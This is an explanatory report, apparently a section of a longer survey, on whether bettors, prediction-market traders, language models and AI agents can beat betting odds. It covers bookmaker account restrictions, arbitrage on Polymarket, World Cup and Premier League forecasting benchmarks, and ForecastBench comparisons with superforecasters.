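The pattern is less clear in practice. Even real edges usually shrink a little in new data, because researchers are more likely to publish a rule if luck improved its original results. Traders may also learn about a result before it is published, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting.

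The odds offer a more sensitive test than the results of whether bettors are competing an edge away. If they are, the odds must move against the betting rule, whereas if the edge was luck, only the results change. For home underdogs, a researcher could compare the spreads before and after publication with those from a fixed rating formula. Results scatter around the Las Vegas spread by about 13.3 points, but the spread differs from the simple win-loss model by only about 3.3 points. By a rough calculation, a half-point shift in the spreads would be detectable in about five seasons of home-underdog games, compared with nearly 80 seasons using the results.

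Closing line value also helps show how quickly an edge disappears. If a rule picks teams whose odds later shorten, other bettors are reaching the same conclusion, and the edge may remain at the opening odds after it has disappeared at the closing odds.

The tennis "buzz" strategy probably never had an edge, because its profit came from one wrong price. Kaunitz and colleagues' football strategy kept working on new matches until bookmakers restricted their accounts.

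### How many winners do bookmakers limit?

Andrew Rhodes, the chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, published figures on how common such restrictions are at some of the largest online bookmakers. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025) reports that these firms had restricted 643,779 (4.3%) of their 14.9 million active accounts for commercial reasons. The most common restriction was a lower stake factor, the share of the normal maximum bet that a customer may place. Almost 60% of the customers with a reduced stake factor could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum. The firms had closed 2.2% of all active accounts.

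About 47% of the restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. These figures imply the firms restricted about 8% of winning accounts and 3% of losing ones. Most winners are not restricted, probably because most of them are lucky and the bookmaker expects to win the money back. Bookmakers also seem to look at more than profits, since about half of the restricted customers were losing money.

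The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) includes an analysis showing that the state's licensed sportsbooks consider whether customers beat the closing line when setting their betting limits. Customers who consistently beat it were more likely to have their limits lowered, and those who didn't were more likely to have them raised. The sportsbooks had limited only 0.64% of accounts, but they cut about 70% of those to less than a quarter of the normal maximum. Six months later, most customers' stake factors (their limits relative to the normal maximum) were the same, even where their closing line value had changed substantially.

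These percentages are shares of all accounts, most of which belong to casual customers. Restrictions are much more common among serious bettors. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise* reports a survey of almost 10,000 bettors in which 31.9% had faced a restriction in the previous year, up from 25.6% in 2023. Respondents chose to take part, so people with a grievance are probably overrepresented.

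When a bookmaker limits a bettor's stakes, he loses most of his income even if his edge stays the same. A bettor with a 3% edge who places 1,000 bets a year at €500 each can expect to earn €15,000. If his bookmaker cuts his stake factor to 1%, he can bet only €5 at a time and expect to earn €150.

Regulators have mostly asked bookmakers to be open about restrictions. Rhodes says British bookmakers may manage their commercial risks and have no duty to accept bets, but should tell customers how and why they might be restricted. Massachusetts has since drafted a rule requiring sportsbooks to notify limited customers, including those limited years ago, according to the trade news site InGame.

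### Exchanges and automated traders

An exchange has less reason than a bookmaker to turn away winning bettors, because their profits come from other customers and the exchange earns fees from both. A consultant told the Massachusetts regulator that the best answer to limits on bettors would be to admit exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that accept skilled bettors (Dorson 2025, *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*).

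But a bettor on an exchange needs someone to trade with. Most large prediction markets use an order book, a list of the prices and quantities at which traders are willing to buy and sell. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that traders often find no counterparty in thinly traded contracts. In busy contracts, the counterparty is often a professional. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes how Kalshi recruits trading firms and hedge funds to quote prices.

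Traders close simple gaps quickly. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) examined 75 million order-book snapshots from 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They first looked for chances to buy both sides of a contract for less than the $1 that the pair is guaranteed to pay. They found seven during play, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Their system took 3.6 to 5.5 seconds to check every market, so it must have missed many shorter gaps and could not time the seven precisely.

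Price gaps between related contracts were more common. A trader who buys "the favourite wins" for 60 cents and "the underdog wins or loses by one point" for 39 cents pays 99 cents and always gets back at least a dollar. Cheng and colleagues found 290 such opportunities, nearly all during play, when they typically lasted 16 seconds. The median return was about 1%. In most cases the trader could buy only about 15 pairs, for a profit of about 15 cents.

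Profits also seem to have fallen over time. Polymarket lets traders convert certain sets of "no" contracts into digital dollars and "yes" contracts before an event ends. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, tracked the profits from these conversions. The median profit per conversion was about one dollar until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. The decline could reflect growing competition, although the mix of markets also changed. Neither study identified which traders were automated, but people can't regularly spot and close gaps in a few seconds by hand.

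Estimates of total profit depend heavily on what counts as arbitrage, which means trading on inconsistent prices for a guaranteed gain. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Gebele and colleagues used much stricter criteria and found $291,424 for the same period.

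Price gaps last longer when traders have to tie up money to close them. If an event has three possible outcomes and the "yes" contracts cost 97 cents in total, buying all three guarantees a profit, but the trader has to wait for the result because Polymarket doesn't convert the set into cash sooner. In samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 gaps of this kind and only 36 that traders could convert immediately. Of 624 gaps they timed, 366 stayed open for at least 50 minutes.

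Price gaps between platforms also persist because profiting from them ties up money. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched equivalent contracts across ten platforms and found average price differences of 2% to 4% after trading costs. A trader who buys "yes" on one platform and "no" on another must leave money on both until the event is over. If that takes a year, a 3% gap pays about as much as a savings account. The contracts may also have different settlement rules. Kalshi settles its New York temperature contract on readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport.

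### Why some edge always remains

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices can't reflect all information when information is costly. If prices did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would stop reflecting it. A market can therefore settle only where prices are wrong by enough to repay the people who correct them.

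Suppose a firm needs €50,000 a year to run a good model of lower-division football and can bet €5 million a year. One firm alone has an edge of 6%, but with n firms the edge falls to 6%/n because their bets move the odds. Six firms each have an edge of 1% and earn €50,000, just enough to cover the model. A seventh would cut each firm's earnings to about €43,000, which is less than the model costs, so one firm would leave. The edge therefore stays near 1%, the yearly cost of the model divided by the amount a firm can bet in a year.

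A particular method can still lose its edge completely. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a trading rule becomes less profitable as more traders adopt it, while a more powerful rule can stay profitable until it spreads too. A firm that keeps using the same model may earn nothing after a few years, even though whoever has the best model still earns about 1%.

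By the same argument, pricing errors should last longer in small markets and those with tight betting limits. If each firm could bet only €500,000 a year, it would need an edge of 10% to cover the same costs. The American exchange PredictIt limited traders to $850 per contract during the 2024 presidential election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* reports that PredictIt's price implied a 53% chance of a Donald Trump win on average in the final month, compared with 57% to 60% on exchanges without such a cap. If the true probability was 58%, a trader who spent the full $850 could expect to make about $80, which would not pay for much research.

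## Do language models and AI agents beat the betting market on sport?

In the tests published by September 2026, no language model beat the betting market on sport by more than luck could explain. The best models forecast the 2026 World Cup about as well as the odds, but they could look up the odds. AI agents that bet throughout a Premier League season lost money on average, and some went broke.

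These tests used models that GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 have since succeeded.

### Forecasts of the 2026 World Cup

Forecasting World Cup matches before they are played is a clean test because the models can't have memorised the results. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, seven models forecast all 104 matches. Each model made twelve forecasts per match, one for each combination of three times (when the stage of the tournament opened, a day before kick-off and two hours before), web search on or off, and two versions of the instructions. The prompt contained only basic facts such as the teams, the venue and the kick-off time.

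The table compares the closing odds with forecasts the models made two hours before kick-off, using web search. The Brier scores are three-way, so a forecast that gives all three results equal chances scores 0.667.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.497 | 0.842 | 63.5% |
| Closing odds | 0.498 | 0.844 | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.500 | 0.846 | 64.4% |
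| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.506 | 0.859 | 63.5% |
| Average of the seven models | 0.507 | 0.857 | 64.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.517 | 0.871 | 61.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.518 | 0.875 | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.529 | 0.888 | 60.1% |

Gemini's lead over the odds was 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.008. It was also the best of seven models, and the best of several similar forecasters has usually been partly lucky. Mistral Large picked the most winners but had the second-worst Brier score, so accuracy percentages are again a poor guide to the quality of probability forecasts.

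Much of Gemini's lead of 0.002 could also come from the way *LLM-SoccerArena* removes the bookmakers' margin. It uses proportional rescaling, and in Goto and colleagues' comparison a better formula lowered one bookmaker's log loss by 0.0013.

It would take about 5,000 matches to detect a model's true lead of 0.001, by a rough calculation from the width of the interval. The benchmark's developers planned to add the Spanish, English and German leagues from August 2026. Together those leagues play 1,066 matches a season, so the test would still take nearly five years.

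*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* describes a second test on the same matches, called WC2026-Agents. Its developers used Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok through their consumer apps. About a day before each match, each assistant searched the web, gave its probabilities and decided whether to place a virtual bet of up to $100.

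The market had the best Brier score, at 0.4688. Claude scored 0.4705, Grok 0.4706, ChatGPT 0.4729 and Gemini 0.4828. But on log loss, Grok (0.803) and Claude (0.806) slightly beat the market (0.807). None of these gaps means much over 104 matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in one test and last in the other, on the same matches, so the model rankings aren't reliable either.

The market was also easier to beat here than in *LLM-SoccerArena*, because its prices were mostly one bookmaker's opening odds, and assistants searching the web a day before kick-off may have seen later odds.

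Other World Cup tests found much the same. In *WorldCup Arena*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) had six models with web search predict every match. On average, the models picked the right result 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favourite. Each model predicted between 8 and 14 draws, but 27 matches were level after 90 minutes. Only one of their twelve semi-final predictions was right.

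*WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated project with almost the same name, reports the highest accuracy. Its best system, Claude Opus 4.7 with search, was right 70.7% of the time. The bookmaker BetVictor's favourite won 68.3% of the time, Polymarket's 65.4%, and the most popular pick in a group of football fans 69.7%. These percentages come from slightly different sets of matches and forecasts made at different times, and the 2.4-point gap between Claude and BetVictor is only two or three matches.

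*AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026) ranked ten AI assistants on their forecasts of the entire tournament, but it didn't compare them with betting odds, so it can't show whether any of them beat the market.

### How much comes from reading the odds?

A model with web search can score almost as well as the market by finding the odds and repeating them with small changes. Bookmakers' odds are easy to find, and the models in *LLM-SoccerArena* evidently found them, since the explanations for their forecasts mentioned markets or odds 60.2 percentage points more often when they had web search.

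Models without search still forecast quite well. A day before kick-off, their average Brier score was 0.535, and search lowered it to 0.512, an improvement of 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040). Without search, the models improved on a forecaster who gives each result a one-third chance by about 78% as much as the closing odds did. With search, they improved by about 92% as much. So most of their skill came from what they had learned about the teams in training, and search closed roughly 60% of the remaining gap to the market.

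It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the odds. With search, explanations also mentioned recent form 68.0 percentage points more often and injuries or line-ups 53.0 points more often, and they don't show which of these factors changed the forecast. In WC2026-Agents, Claude cited the odds in every forecast and Gemini in only 12%, yet the correlation between each assistant's probabilities and the market's was between 0.97 and 0.99, with Gemini's the lowest.

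The models also agree closely with one another. All four assistants in WC2026-Agents picked the same result in 92% of matches, and the seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* had an average correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities. Those seven models agreed about as closely without search as with it, so most of the agreement must come from something other than reading the same odds, probably from similar training data.

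Averaging forecasts helps little when the models make the same mistakes. The average of the seven models improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. Before the tournament, the seven models made 28 forecasts of who would win Group K, and all 28 had Portugal winning, but Colombia won the group.

Tests that gave every model the odds help separate the effect of odds from the effect of search. Wang, Gui and colleagues gave nine systems a package of squads, form, statistics, news and any available odds, with no search. Three of those models also had a version that searched for its own evidence, and all three scored higher overall with the package. Search seems to add little once a model has the odds and the main team news. It did help in *LLM-SoccerArena*, where the models without search had almost no information.

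Every prompt that Wang, Bian and colleagues used included a bookmaker's handicap line, which gives the favourite and the number of goals it is favoured by. Their models picked the favourite in 85.6% to 90.4% of matches. The test can't show what the models would have predicted without that line.

Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, instead told their agents not to use odds or bookmakers' predictions. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One relied mainly on statistics and another on news such as injuries and press conferences. A third criticised their forecasts, and a fourth combined everything. For each of the last 56 World Cup matches, the forecasting agents gave three likely scorelines with probabilities.

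Without help from the betting market, the news agent scored 1.066 on the main measure, ahead of the market at 1.033, the combining agent at 1.030 and the statistics agent at 1.009. Its small lead over the market comes from a flaw in the measure, which multiplies the probability of each of a forecaster's three scorelines by the points that scoreline would have earned in a prediction game, then adds the products. A forecaster can therefore raise its score just by claiming higher probabilities. The news agent gave its three scorelines a combined probability of 0.386, while the market gave its three 0.359. Per unit of probability, the market earned more points (2.88 against 2.76).

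The market's single most likely score was also right more often than the news agent's, in 11 of the 56 matches against 7. The agents were told not to use odds, but they had Google Search, and no technical filter blocked bookmakers' pages.

A pooling weight, like the one Pitcan calculated for the Dixon-Coles model, would show whether a language model's forecasts contain information that the odds don't. None of these World Cup tests includes one, so Gemini could have nearly tied with the closing odds either by copying them or by using information they lacked.

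### Virtual bets on the World Cup

In WC2026-Agents, three of the four assistants made a virtual profit. The last row of the table shows the result of staking $100 on the market's favourite in every match.

| Bettor | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return | Bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8.0% | 36% |
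| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10.3% | 5% |
| Every favourite | 104 | $10,400 | +$1,041 | +10.0% | 0% |

Backing every favourite earned more dollars than any of the assistants did, but only because the total stake was larger. Its return per dollar staked was about the same as Grok's, since Grok backed the favourite 95% of the time. Neither return is evidence of skill, because the standard error on 104 bets at these odds is about 7 percentage points and favourites happened to do well in this tournament.

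The results behind the table are also in some doubt. The market's favourite was right in 71 matches in this test, but in only 66 in *LLM-SoccerArena* and 67 in the test by Wang, Bian and colleagues. Different odds can produce a different favourite in a close match, but opening odds are unlikely to be so much better than closing ones. All three tests are meant to use the score after 90 minutes, as bookmakers do. According to its paper, WC2026-Agents counts matches decided on penalties as draws, but the paper doesn't mention matches won in extra time, which are also draws after 90 minutes.

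If the paper counted five extra-time wins as wins for the favourite, correcting this would cut the profit from backing every favourite from $1,041 to about $235, because each winning bet paid back $161 on average. The assistants' profits would shrink too. This is only a guess from the totals, but it would also explain why the odds had a much better Brier score in this test than in *LLM-SoccerArena* (0.469 against 0.498).

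Claude lost money because it looked for value in draws and outsiders, despite the favourite-longshot bias. Its bets against the favourite lost 24%. The paper concludes that betting against the favourite lost money for all four assistants, but its figures show that Grok earned 33% on such bets. Grok placed only five, which is too few to show whether the strategy works.

Grok staked more when it was more confident, while Claude had a slight tendency to stake more on less likely results. Kelly staking calls for smaller stakes on less likely results when the edge is the same, so a 10% edge justifies staking 10% of the bettor's money at odds of 2.00 but only 2.5% at odds of 5.00.

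### Agents that build their own models

Professional bettors build a forecasting model, test it, size their bets and revise the model as the season goes on. KellyBench, a benchmark by Grady and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can do all of this. Each agent goes through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 Premier League season in order. On each matchday it sees the fixtures and closing odds, writes and runs its own programs on a computer without internet access, and bets on the result of a match or on whether it will have more than 2.5 goals. It then receives the results and detailed player statistics.

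The agent starts with match results going back to 1993, odds from 2002 and player data from 2008. It must bet at least a penny every matchday. A season takes 500 to 1,000 actions and costs about $2,000 to run with a model such as GPT-5.4. Five models each played the season five times. The table shows the change in the agent's money over the season, and how much worse its log loss was than the market's on the bets it placed.

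| Model | Average change | Best run | Worst run | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

These percentages are changes in the bettor's total money, so they aren't comparable with returns per dollar staked. An agent that bet one penny every matchday would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220 starting money, or about 0.5%, which is a better result than any model's average in the table. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no edge and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.

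Every model had a worse log loss than the market, but the comparison covers only the bets the agents placed. A model tends to be most wrong about the bets it rates best, as the models in JockeyBench were.

Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, one each from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. All 25 runs covered the same matches, so they are much weaker evidence than 25 different seasons would be. When Grady and colleagues simulated many seasons by resampling Claude's daily results, about a third ended in profit, so a single profitable season from a newer model would prove very little.

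### What went wrong

Grady and colleagues counted how many of the 25 runs made each of several mistakes.

| Mistake or failure | Runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No general method for newly promoted clubs | 22 |
| Consistently wrong probabilities for draws or long shots | 22 |
| Failed to use the betting tools correctly | 13 |
| No sound method for sizing bets | 9 |
| Declared the season over while it was still running | 8 |
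| Wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it | 7 |
| Never refitted the forecasting model | 7 |
| Let results leak into the model or its backtest | 7 |
| Lost all its money | 6 |

Promoted clubs were difficult because the agents had few recent top-division matches to learn from. Luton Town had not played in the top division since 1992, so it didn't appear in the match results. One GLM-5 run found that its apparent edge on Luton was an error in its model and stopped betting on the club's matches, but it kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, which were also promoted that year.

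Several agents understood a problem and still didn't fix it. One GLM-5 run wrote three reviews of its own performance, each of which correctly blamed a fixed 25% chance of a draw and too much home advantage. A Kimi K2.5 run wrote a correct function for fractional Kelly staking but never managed to call it. The run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. (The paper scales all amounts to a starting sum of £100,000.)

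Runs that kept refitting their models and changing their approach lost 11.1% on average, while those that never changed lost 70.0%. This doesn't prove that adapting helps, since the runs that adapted came mostly from the two best AI models, which were better in other ways too.

### Could the agents have done better?

The agents may have done badly because nobody could have done well with the same data. To check, Grady and colleagues asked people who had worked at betting funds to help write a scoring guide for the quality of a strategy. It has 45 criteria and a maximum of 52 points. For example, an agent gets two points for fractional Kelly staking, one for full Kelly and none for using neither. Claude had the highest average, at 26.5% of the maximum, followed by GPT-5.4 at 22.3%. Gemini came last at 8.8%.

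Runs with higher strategy scores lost less. About 55% of the runs that scored 5 points or fewer went bankrupt, compared with about 8% of those that scored 11 to 18. Part of this gap exists because the scoring guide gives points for careful staking, which prevents bankruptcy whether or not the forecasts are good.

Two people also attempted the task, each with a week to build a model. One had two years' experience of football modelling, and their strategy scored 73.1% on the guide and made 5.1%, from only 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. A standard Dixon-Coles model lost 15.4%, and three of the five AI models lost more.

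The 5.1% profit is weak evidence that the market was beatable. The strategy's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money. The modeller, who had tried about 260 features and kept fewer than 10, blamed the bookmaker's margin and having only public data. The comparison does show that a careful person with the same data bets much less often and avoids disastrous losses.

Grady and colleagues also tried to help Claude. Giving it more than 30 research papers didn't improve its results, and neither did switching to Anthropic's own coding software, Claude Code. When Claude had access to the scoring guide, its strategy score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. So it could follow a good approach when given one, but it didn't come up with that approach alone.

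### How far the KellyBench results can be trusted

The season was over before the developers trained any of the models, so the models may have learned the results in training. During one run, GPT-5.4 noted in its reasoning that it knew the score of Burnley against Manchester City, but followed its statistical model. The instructions required every agent to follow a rules-based strategy and said that any agent that didn't would be banned from betting. Grady and colleagues read the agents' records and think the agents complied.

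Any memory of the season could only have helped the agents, so it can't explain their losses. But memory would be a serious problem if a newer model made a profit, even if the model didn't remember individual scores. The 2023–24 season had 3.28 goals per match, well above the usual 2.67, and 82 draws instead of about 97. An agent that knew this could leave out the usual adjustment for draws and make money by betting against them, and its strategy would still look like a set of rules. Grady and colleagues plan to move to live matches once models start to do well.

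The odds made the task hard. The Premier League is among the most efficient betting markets, and closing odds may already reflect team line-ups, which the agents didn't have. They also lacked the detailed player-tracking data that professional firms can buy. The bookmaker's margin was 5.3%, in the middle of a range from 2% to 7%. A good forecaster would have a better chance of making a profit at low-margin odds, or at the odds available a few days earlier.

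Grady and colleagues also tested only single agents. A team of agents that divided up the work might build better models, but testing this would be expensive at $2,000 a run.

Newer models should do better on this benchmark even if they have no edge. Many of the worst losses came from agents misusing tools, abandoning seasons or placing absurdly large bets, and an agent that avoided these mistakes would finish with close to its starting bankroll. To make a profit, an agent would need information that the closing odds lack. Player data is the most likely source, but the agents barely used most of it.

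## Do AI systems outforecast human crowds on questions outside sport?

On questions about politics, economics and technology, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as panels of expert human forecasters, but no published test shows them clearly ahead. They have not reliably beaten market prices either, although combining one system's forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone.

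### How ForecastBench works

The best-known test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet.

Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from public sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from Polymarket and three forecasting sites (Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). Forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. For Metaculus questions, this "price" is a weighted median of users' forecasts.

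The institute reports accuracy on an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average squared error))

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster who gave every actual outcome a probability of 68.9% would score 68.9.

Entrants in different rounds answer different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post based on the benchmark's public code and data, explains the adjustment for market questions. The adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market. If the price was 0.80 and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 0.90 has a squared error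 of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, and one who said 0.70 has an adjusted score of +0.05.

The institute turns the average adjusted score back into an index by adding a constant C, the market's average squared error over all market questions, before taking the square root. On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. A forecaster's overall index is the plain average of its results on market and dataset questions.

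### The claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster forecast. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several language models.

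The one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and calculating base rates. In early results, 17 AI entries were already ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions.

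According to Harford, by October superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and the general public 62.8. Language models with no special tuning scored over 61.

A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a small sample can hide a real difference. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had been settled. The institute says that comparing them with today's AI systems depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

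The institute planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still collecting human forecasts. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July post for its claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions.

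### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied within days with *Not So Fast*, which argues that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a human record that has not changed since 2024. The superforecasters also barely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments show that teams do better than individuals.

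A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite objection, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. Both objections are partly right. The human benchmark combined about eight forecasts per question, so it had some of the benefit of a crowd but none of the benefit of discussion. Cassi's system also combines several models, so the reader's objection applies less to that system than to a single chatbot.

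Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment about novel events. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is close to a dataset question.

Its most serious objection is that the leading systems may be copying market prices. The institute had earlier reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. If the leading systems also make only small changes to the price, their high scores mostly reflect the market's skill.

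Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the superiority of human forecasters, but anyone can check the frozen baseline and the displayed prices.

### What copying the price would score

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero, because that price is the standard of comparison. The forecaster's index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.26.

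But entrants see a price that is ten days older. On 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the older one had an average squared error of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference, 0.0076, to C gives 0.0845, which converts to a score of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93. Dominus calls this the copier line. On 11 August, Cassi scored 5.67 points above the line and the superforecasters 4.67. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored at or below the line.

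The institute tested how much the market price helps by running its baseline models on the same questions with and without it. The typical model scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price.

Dominus then tested whether each entry's gap from the market could be luck. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the entry's average adjusted score varied. Because so many tests produce some significant results by chance, Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

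Dominus describes this as a failure to beat the price that entrants were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price from ten days later. The institute chose that price because its entrants can search the web and may look up newer prices. Some of the 442 may have done as well as the older price. On the leaderboard, 35 entries scored between the two copier lines, so the choice of price matters but doesn't change the overall result.

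Only two entries came out significantly ahead at the usual 2.5% level before the correction.

| Entry | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Before the correction, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market. The true gap could be zero for the other 90. If it were zero for all of them, about two would be expected to come out significantly ahead by chance, as happened here.

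Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark from the beginning, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because it led the same leaderboard. If 90 independent entries were exactly as good as the market, at least one would have a p-value of 0.004 or less about 30% of the time.

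Cassi's ranking above the superforecasters in the table means little. The difference of 0.0047 has a standard error of about 0.012, by a rough calculation from the two intervals. A real difference would have to be about 0.025 to be detectable, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

Comparing the published index across dates can also mislead. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. The index fell because the constant C rose by 37% as harder questions were settled.

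It is unclear how many systems copy the market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market, including 9 above 0.99. But a good independent forecaster would also agree with a good market most of the time. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

The best evidence that an AI system can add information to a market price comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten AI agents independently research each question and give a probability. A supervising agent then runs new searches to resolve their disagreements, and replaces the average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change.

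The last step corrects for language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. The system multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%.

Alur and colleagues measured the effect of each step on 498 ForecastBench questions. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
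| With the supervising agent | 0.1125 |
| After correcting for caution | 0.1076 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.1110 |
| General public median | 0.1451 |

The small lead over the superforecasters is not statistically significant. It remained when Alur and colleagues also corrected the human forecasts for caution.

They also built a harder test from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, excluding sport. They asked the system to forecast each market at five dates, which gave 1,610 questions, and blocked it from looking up prices. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the system's 0.126. The most accurate blend of the two gave the system a pooling weight of 0.33 and scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone. By contrast, Pitcan's football model got a weight of zero when blended with closing odds.

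These numbers also show how much the system disagreed with the market. The best weight on the system is

w = ½ × (1 − (system's Brier score − market's Brier score) / D)

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. For w to be 0.33, D must be about 0.045, so the system was typically about 21 percentage points away from the price. This is strong evidence that it wasn't copying the market. The blend typically differed from the price by a third of that, or about 7 cents on a one-dollar contract. On a 50-cent contract, that would be an edge of 14% before trading costs.

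There are two reasons to doubt that anyone could earn so much. First, Alur and colleagues included markets in which people had traded only 5,000 contracts in total, so there may have been few people to trade with at the recorded price. Second, the five questions from each market share one outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to the 322 markets than to the 1,610 questions, and the 95% interval for the system's weight, 0.12 to 0.47, may be too narrow.

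Part of the gain may also have come from the correction for caution. Le found that political prices on Kalshi are too close to 50%, sometimes by about as much as the language models' forecasts were in Alur and colleagues' study. Blending such a price with forecasts further from 50% can improve it even if those forecasts add no new information about the event. A fairer test would first correct the market's prices in the same way, then check whether the system still got a positive weight in the blend.

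Leakage is a danger because the events had already happened when the system forecast them. An article dated before the cut-off may have been updated later. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the cut-off. To check the effect, they changed the forecast to 50% on every ForecastBench question with at least five suspicious results, which raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. If leakage was similar in the harder test, it explains little of the blend's 0.005 gain.

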